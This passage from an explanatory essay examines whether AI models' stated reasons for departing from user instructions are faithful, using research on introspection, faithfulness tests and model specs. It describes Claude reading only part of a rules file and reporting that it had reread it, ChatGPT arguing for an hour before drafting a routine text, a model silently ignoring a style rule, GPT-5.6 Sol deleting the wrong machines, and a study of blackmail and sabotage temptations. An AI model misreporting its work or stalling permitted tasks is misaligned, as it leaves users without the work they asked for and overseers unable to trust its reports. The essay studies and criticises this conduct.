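The lowest rates are encouraging, but they come from questions with a correct answer that the model could look for. A preference for the passive voice can't be checked against a correct answer, so rationalisation could be more common in disputes about style.

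Changing the order of the names might also change which facts a model recalls, and that would produce contradictory answers without any rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, partly because their probes found traces of the leaning before the reasoning began. The leaning doesn't depend on preference training. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only the initial training on text, rationalised on 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for a closely related model with the later training.

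### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests whether a model can tell what it meant to write. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

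Lindsey repeated the test after adding a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity while it read the sentence. The pattern was the model's activity when asked about bread, minus the average for other words. With this addition, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own choice and invented a reason for thinking of it, then backed away from that reason because it sounded strange. In another example, it invented a more plausible reason and stood by it.

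Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern before the reply made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to deny that it meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its internal state from before the reply, which is a real but limited form of self-knowledge. But that state can be misleading, because Lindsey chose the word, and so the model's claim that it meant the word and the reason it gave were both false.

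If this applies to style, a model that tends to use the passive by default would probably say that it did so deliberately. Even if that is true, it may not have done so for the readers' sake.

Lindsey reports a related test in which the model had to notice that someone had added a pattern and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and almost never reported a pattern when there was none. Lindsey warns that the setting is artificial and that the model may make up details beyond the basic report.

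Later work suggests that models are better at noticing a disturbance than at describing it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and the best results when models were playing the assistant role they were trained for. A model might likewise notice that something went wrong in its text but misidentify the cause.

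### Self-descriptions and self-criticism

A model may also describe its general habits, for example by saying that it tends to be concise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared such descriptions with behaviour. Each of the 25 models rated itself on 300 items 30 times and replied to 20 ordinary requests five times each.

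Models that described themselves as wordier didn't reliably write more words. The correlation was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.47. With so few models, a moderate relationship is still possible. Self-described verbosity correlated more strongly with human readers' ratings of the replies, at 0.40, though that interval also includes zero. The items covered disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, so models' self-descriptions may reflect their padding slightly better than their length.

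The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings across the study's five traits was 0.09. Yet each model's self-ratings were very stable from one run to the next, so getting the same self-description twice doesn't confirm that it's accurate. When Contreras replaced the direct statements with a choice between scenarios, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one.

A specific mistake gives a model something more definite to explain. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions that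 gave the models no background on the texts, while the explanations also come from sessions with other prompts.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
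| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33%. The models blamed the text or the setup in only four of the 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical model and opened 108 of its explanations by thanking the user, but it was the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that these explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

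DeepSeek had more mistakes to explain than most models, and stereotyping may well have caused them, so its low accuracy doesn't prove that its explanations depended on anything besides the errors. GPT-4o was about equally inaccurate but mentioned stereotypes in only two explanations, which is stronger evidence that how a model explains its errors depends on more than the errors.

Lee also tried a prompt reminding models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, while DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be due to chance. So the hint didn't help DeepSeek, even though it concerned much the same mistake that DeepSeek could describe fluently afterwards. The study used only three texts and counted a word stem instead of having people interpret the explanations.

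A model's admission needs checking as much as its defence does. When Claude said it had "optimized against the check" by reading only part of a rules file, its tool-call log showed that it had read only part of the file, but not why. People tend to believe confessions because confessing usually harms the speaker. A model loses nothing by confessing, and may even benefit if training rewards it for agreeing with an unhappy user.

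### What explanations can predict

Explanations still carry some information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then changed one or two details of the case. Other models had to predict the new answer, with and without the original explanation. The team calculated:

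gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would remove 30% of it. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that an observer lacks. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the novel, by contrast, outsiders did as well as the readers.

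But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the principle still applied, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

The percentages come from choices between two options in cases about patients, employees and road accidents, so they don't apply to defences of style. The same method can still be used to test those defences, because a reason that really guides a model should also guide it when the details change.

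### Removing the reason

A user can test a model's stated reason by removing the condition the model cited and checking whether it still deviates from the instruction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that nobody can see everything that influenced a decision, but an experimenter can change one thing in the prompt and compare the effect on the decision with the model's explanation.

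For the paragraph on street trees, the model's reason was that its sentences open with what the reader cares about. The test would go like this:

1. Ask the model why it broke the rule, and press for a condition that could have been different, such as who the readers are.
2. Check that the condition is true. If the request or the text contradicts it, the reason has already failed.
3. In a new conversation, repeat the request and all its rules, and add a sentence that removes the condition: "The readers work for the city and want to know what it does."
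4. In other new conversations, send the request unchanged, and with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.
5. Run each version about ten times and count the replies that break the rule.

Opening the new sentence with the city suits the readers and makes the sentence active, so the model's stated reason is no longer a reason to use the passive. New conversations are necessary because a model tends to stick to an answer that is still in its context.

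*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a more careful version of this test on six open models. Each model chose among candidates with short profiles, then named one it had rejected and what that profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall*, citing the lack of any mention of the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating a year of death, the model switched to that film and cited the sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't change the model's choice.

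The overall results were mixed. In one run with three models and 387 cases, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Three other models showed no clear difference, and neither did the original three when choosing among six candidates instead of four.

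Rastogi's results also show why the checks in steps 2 and 4 matter. In a pilot, about a third of the specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. The clearest effect in the study came from irrelevant sentences, which changed the choice more when Rastogi added them to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Without that comparison, a user could mistake the effect of any edit for the effect of removing the reason.

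If the model uses the passive in nine of ten replies to the unchanged request and in eight of ten when the readers work for the city, the stated reason explains little or nothing. If the second count falls to two of ten, and the count with the irrelevant sentence stays near nine, the condition probably matters, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Five runs of each version are too few unless the result is extreme, because even four against one could easily be luck.

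If a deviation survives the test, the stated reason may still be one of several causes. The model might use the passive both to suit its readers and by default, so that removing either cause leaves the other. If the deviation disappears, this shows that the condition affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model observed this in itself. It may have guessed correctly, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do. The difference hardly matters to the user, who has found a sentence that makes the model follow the rule.

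Some defences, such as "the passive simply reads better", contain no condition that a user could remove. The user can instead reverse the rule and ask for the passive throughout, much as Arcuschin and colleagues reversed their questions. If the model then uses the active voice and defends it as reading better, a preference for the passive can't have caused the original deviation.

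## When a model may depart from an instruction

In *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that a brief drafting task had turned into an argument with ChatGPT that lasted more than an hour. The user suspected a dating website of using automated tactics to keep people engaged, and based the request on that suspicion. ChatGPT gave its opinion of what the user should and shouldn't say, and the user had to defend the request. The user was waiting to speak to a doctor at the time and blames the argument for a good deal of anger and anxiety.

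This is one person's account, without a transcript, the wording of the request or the name of the model, so nobody else can judge whether there was a sensible reason for ChatGPT to object. There might have been, because a message on a dating site can affect its recipient, whereas the choice between active and passive voice affects only the user's own text.

The user spent the hour persuading ChatGPT to do the work at all, whereas a one-line warning under a finished draft would have taken seconds to read. The case supports the conclusion that ChatGPT should not hold up routine drafting, editing and translation over its opinions, but not the user's broader conclusion that it should keep unsolicited opinions out of such work.

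### Four ways to disagree

A model that thinks an instruction is a mistake can object but comply, ask about it before starting, depart from it openly, or depart from it without saying so. The table applies these options to the request for an active-voice paragraph about street trees.

| Response | What the model does | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Object and comply | Writes every sentence in the active voice, then suggests a passive version of one | A sentence to read |
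| Ask first | Asks whether the rule has exceptions before writing anything | A delay and a reply |
| Depart openly | Leaves one sentence passive and points it out | A decision, and perhaps a second request |
| Depart silently | Leaves sentences passive and doesn't mention it | The work of finding them, if the user notices at all |

Asking the user first makes sense when a wrong guess would waste hours or do permanent damage, as when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted work on the wrong virtual machines. A model can write or replace a 60-word paragraph in seconds, so asking first saves little time.

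A model that claims its version is better hasn't departed openly from an instruction unless it also names the rule it broke. In the street-tree example, the model's note praises the sentences for opening "with what the reader cares about" but leaves out that they are passive. A user who read only the note would think the model had followed the rule and also made a clever improvement.

According to the forum user, ChatGPT objected and withheld the draft. It also didn't ask a question that the user could have settled with one short answer.

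### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by authority. Its fixed rules came first, then its adjustable system rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and instructions from users. Guidelines ranked below these and were defaults that even an implied preference could override. The model's earlier messages had no authority.

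A model was allowed to ignore an instruction only if the instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one, a later message had replaced it, the model suspected it was a mistake, or the model couldn't follow it. In the last case, the model "should be explicit about this" and follow the remaining instructions if it could.

Under that scheme, the request for active voice is a user instruction, and the model's default style is at most a guideline, so the request takes precedence. A developer whose product writes laboratory reports in the passive could overrule the request. The model couldn't overrule it on grounds of taste, even if it had already praised the passive.

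The exception for suspected mistakes is open to misuse. It covers a user who asks for a paragraph of "under 6 words" and must mean 60, but a confident model could also use it to treat an unfashionable style choice as an error.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the ranking of instructions remained fundamentally the same. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. A model therefore has fewer OpenAI style rules to weigh against a user's style constraint.

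Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, says the revision asks the model to grasp what people want instead of following instructions "word for word". That summary alone could excuse the passive paragraph, since a model can always argue that the user really wanted good prose. OpenAI's own wording in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is narrower, since it calls for good judgement in situations that instructions "don't explicitly address". A request for active voice explicitly addresses the choice of voice, so this wording does not excuse the passive paragraph.

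The revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns that a model following instructions "only literally" fails its users in cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise the considerations it thinks the user has missed but leave the decision to the user, even when it expects the user to change their mind.

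The model may predict that this user, shown both versions of the street-tree paragraph, would choose the passive one. Under the revised Spec, the model can tell the user so, but it should still write the active version even if the prediction is right, because the user hasn't made that choice yet. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance on context, the model should use what it knows about a user without overriding the details of the current request. If a user praised a passive-heavy report last month but asks for active voice today, the model should still use active voice.

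Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. He also thinks the revised Spec is similar to the old one in practice.

OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey. In *our approach to the model spec*, it says that if it trained them to choose according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Much the same argument applies to taste. A model that obeyed only the style rules it approved of would push everyone's writing in one direction, as the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study did when they revised student essays.

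These documents describe what OpenAI is aiming for. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a paragraph ChatGPT writes in the passive voice is not evidence that OpenAI wanted it written that way.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also asks Claude to be open about declining all or part of a task, and not to pass off a weaker result as its best.

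Suppose the user has asked for the street-tree paragraph in the active voice, and the notes include a quotation from a city ordinance, "No tree shall be removed without a permit." Claude should keep the quotation, make everything else active and mention the exception. Rewriting the quotation would take the instruction too literally and misquote the law. Claude would be reading the instruction too liberally if it treated it as a general wish for lively prose and left half the paragraph passive. The user decides how their own paragraph should sound, so Claude should follow the instruction whatever it thinks of the passive voice.

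### The argument over the half-read rules file

One user's Claude reread as few as five lines of a rules file, then reported having reread the file. Commenters on *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* discussed at length whether the model had done anything wrong, and several thought it had used its discretion well.

The fullest defence starts from the premise that a model has limited attention and must keep judging which of its many instructions matter. According to this commenter, Claude treats an unexplained MUST NOT or ALWAYS as strong evidence of "pointy-haired boss nonsense", and a human employee would also skim such a document and skip the rest. The commenter added that commands in that style otherwise appear in the coding tool's standard setup only in a rule against quoting more than 15 words from a copyrighted document. Claude may therefore have grouped the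 user's order with overcautious legal advice. The commenter suspected that training Claude out of this habit would have far worse consequences for far more people.

The commenter accepts that this defence has a limit. If the user had explained that lives depended on reading the whole file and Claude had still read only part of it, the commenter would call Claude misaligned, meaning that its behaviour had departed from what it should aim for.

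The copyright example works against the commenter's case because that rule does have a reason, legal liability, which the prompt apparently leaves out. A model that dismisses unexplained commands as fussiness will sometimes dismiss one whose reason the prompt doesn't state. The commenter also offers no test of how Claude interprets capital letters, so this part of the argument is a guess.

The opposing side mainly argued that instructions may have reasons the model can't see. One commenter imagined Claude Fable rating a successor's outputs and ignoring some instructions that looked unimportant but were there to pin down important behaviour. The people relying on Claude would then be wrong about what it had checked, whether it had refused on purpose or had learned in training to discount instructions in crowded prompts. The commenter thought Claude's only correct response was to say it was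 worried that the prompt contained too many instructions and ask for an explanation of some of them.

The post's title refers to "normalization of deviance," the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, for the way unsafe practices spread when they have no immediate bad consequences. Claude's increasingly narrow readings look similar, though the cause may just be the influence of earlier replies in the conversation, as in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. In either case, if Claude says nothing, users can't correct a departure they don't know about.

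#### Blenders and compilers

Another commenter defended Claude by arguing that no current model follows every instruction, and that failing at something it can't do doesn't make a machine misaligned. The commenter added that nobody calls a blender misaligned when it can't obey an order that its three buttons don't cover, or expects it to announce the problem.

The reply compared Claude to a compiler, which stops at code it can't process and identifies the line. If a file it needs is missing, it doesn't report having used it. The person defending the blender comparison answered that generative AI has never worked that way, and that a prompt isn't a program. Someone else pointed out that even washing machines now report faults, and was told that a washing machine will still ruin your clothes if you press the hot-water button by mistake.

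The blender comparison suits errors a model can't detect, such as an honest miscount, but not the rules file. Claude had read the whole file earlier in the conversation and chose the line limits itself, so it could follow the order and know when it hadn't. It is fair to expect it to report such a failure as a compiler would, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec already set a similar standard for instructions a model can't fulfil. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", added in August 2026.

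The washing machine analogy is more useful for understanding style constraints than its author intended. People accept that a machine washes hot when they press "hot". They would be much less happy if it rejected the setting as a mistake, washed cold and displayed "hot wash complete".

The argument from limited attention hardly applies to one rule about one paragraph, but it is stronger for a prompt with a dozen rules, where Vasileva found that models seldom follow them all. A model may then have to drop some rules, but it would need only one sentence to list the dropped rules it can identify.

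### Too literal and too loose

Following an instruction literally can do harm. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The rules-file post makes a similar point with typing errors. Claude usefully works out what a misspelled request means without stopping to ask, but the post's author suspects that the same readiness to assume led it to skip most of the file.

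Newer models may take instructions too literally more often than earlier ones. In a May 2026 discussion of Claude Opus models, one user reported that examples had become less helpful with Opus 4.7 because it could stick to them too closely, while earlier models had treated them loosely. The user gave no counts to support this impression. If it is typical, a user who illustrates "active voice" with two short sample sentences might get a whole paragraph of sentences built the same way, which would break the rule about varied lengths.

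Poor judgement of intent is the opposite problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in his November review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intent, and says it often does more than the user asked. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with.

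The review is a collection of impressions, but it includes one benchmark result that seems to conflict with them. On the alignment part of GDPx, Astra scored 37.6%, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that different measures of alignment give inconsistent results. Both findings can be true, however, because a model can ask permission before a risky action and still misunderstand an ordinary request that it sees no reason to ask about.

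The worse a model is at guessing intent, the more it should rely on the user's words. Even a model that guesses well gains little by overriding a style rule. Suppose ten users ask for the active voice, and the model is right 80% of the time when it predicts that a user would prefer the passive. If it acts on that prediction for all ten, two of them get text they neither asked for nor want. If it writes the active version for all ten and suggests the passive below, everyone gets what they requested and eight learn of an option they would prefer.

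### Giving the reason for a rule

The same May 2026 discussion began with a user's advice to give Claude the reason along with the rule. The user found that Claude then visibly took instructions into account more often and carried them out better. The user also avoided capital letters and anything that looked like yelling, because summaries of Claude's thinking suggested that it treated such messages as an emotion to manage rather than instructions to carry out. The rules-file post reaches a similar conclusion about explaining a rule's purpose, but neither source gives figures.

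Giving a reason for an instruction could plausibly help the model handle cases that the rule doesn't mention. For example, a user might write, "Use the active voice, because my readers are learning English and lose track of who is doing what." The reason explains why "Rainwater is absorbed by their roots" has to change, and why the model might add a plain explanation after the quoted ordinance. It also answers the complaint about unexplained commands. But the model might use the reason to justify an exception, such as keeping one short passive because it is easy enough for learners. A user who wants no exceptions should probably say so as well as giving the reason.

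The closest experiment concerns training rather than prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this reduced the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions, which they removed before training. In these responses, the assistant behaved properly and also discussed its values and ethics more often. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

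Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when they skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. The rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways too, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the reasons alone.

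The results show that examples with good explanations can teach a model more than examples of good behaviour alone, but not that users will get fewer passives by adding "because my readers are learning English" to an instruction. The "reasoning" in these examples was the explanation given to the user, and the experiment measured the model's later behaviour, not whether its explanations were true. Such training could conceivably also make a model more fluent at justifying departures from a style rule, though nobody has tested that.

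Researchers could easily test this directly by sending the same writing requests with a style rule alone, with the rule and a reason, and with the rule and an irrelevant sentence as long as the reason, then counting the breaches in each group. They should also check whether the remaining breaches are exceptions that the reason supports, such as the quoted ordinance, or the same passives as before with a more plausible justification.
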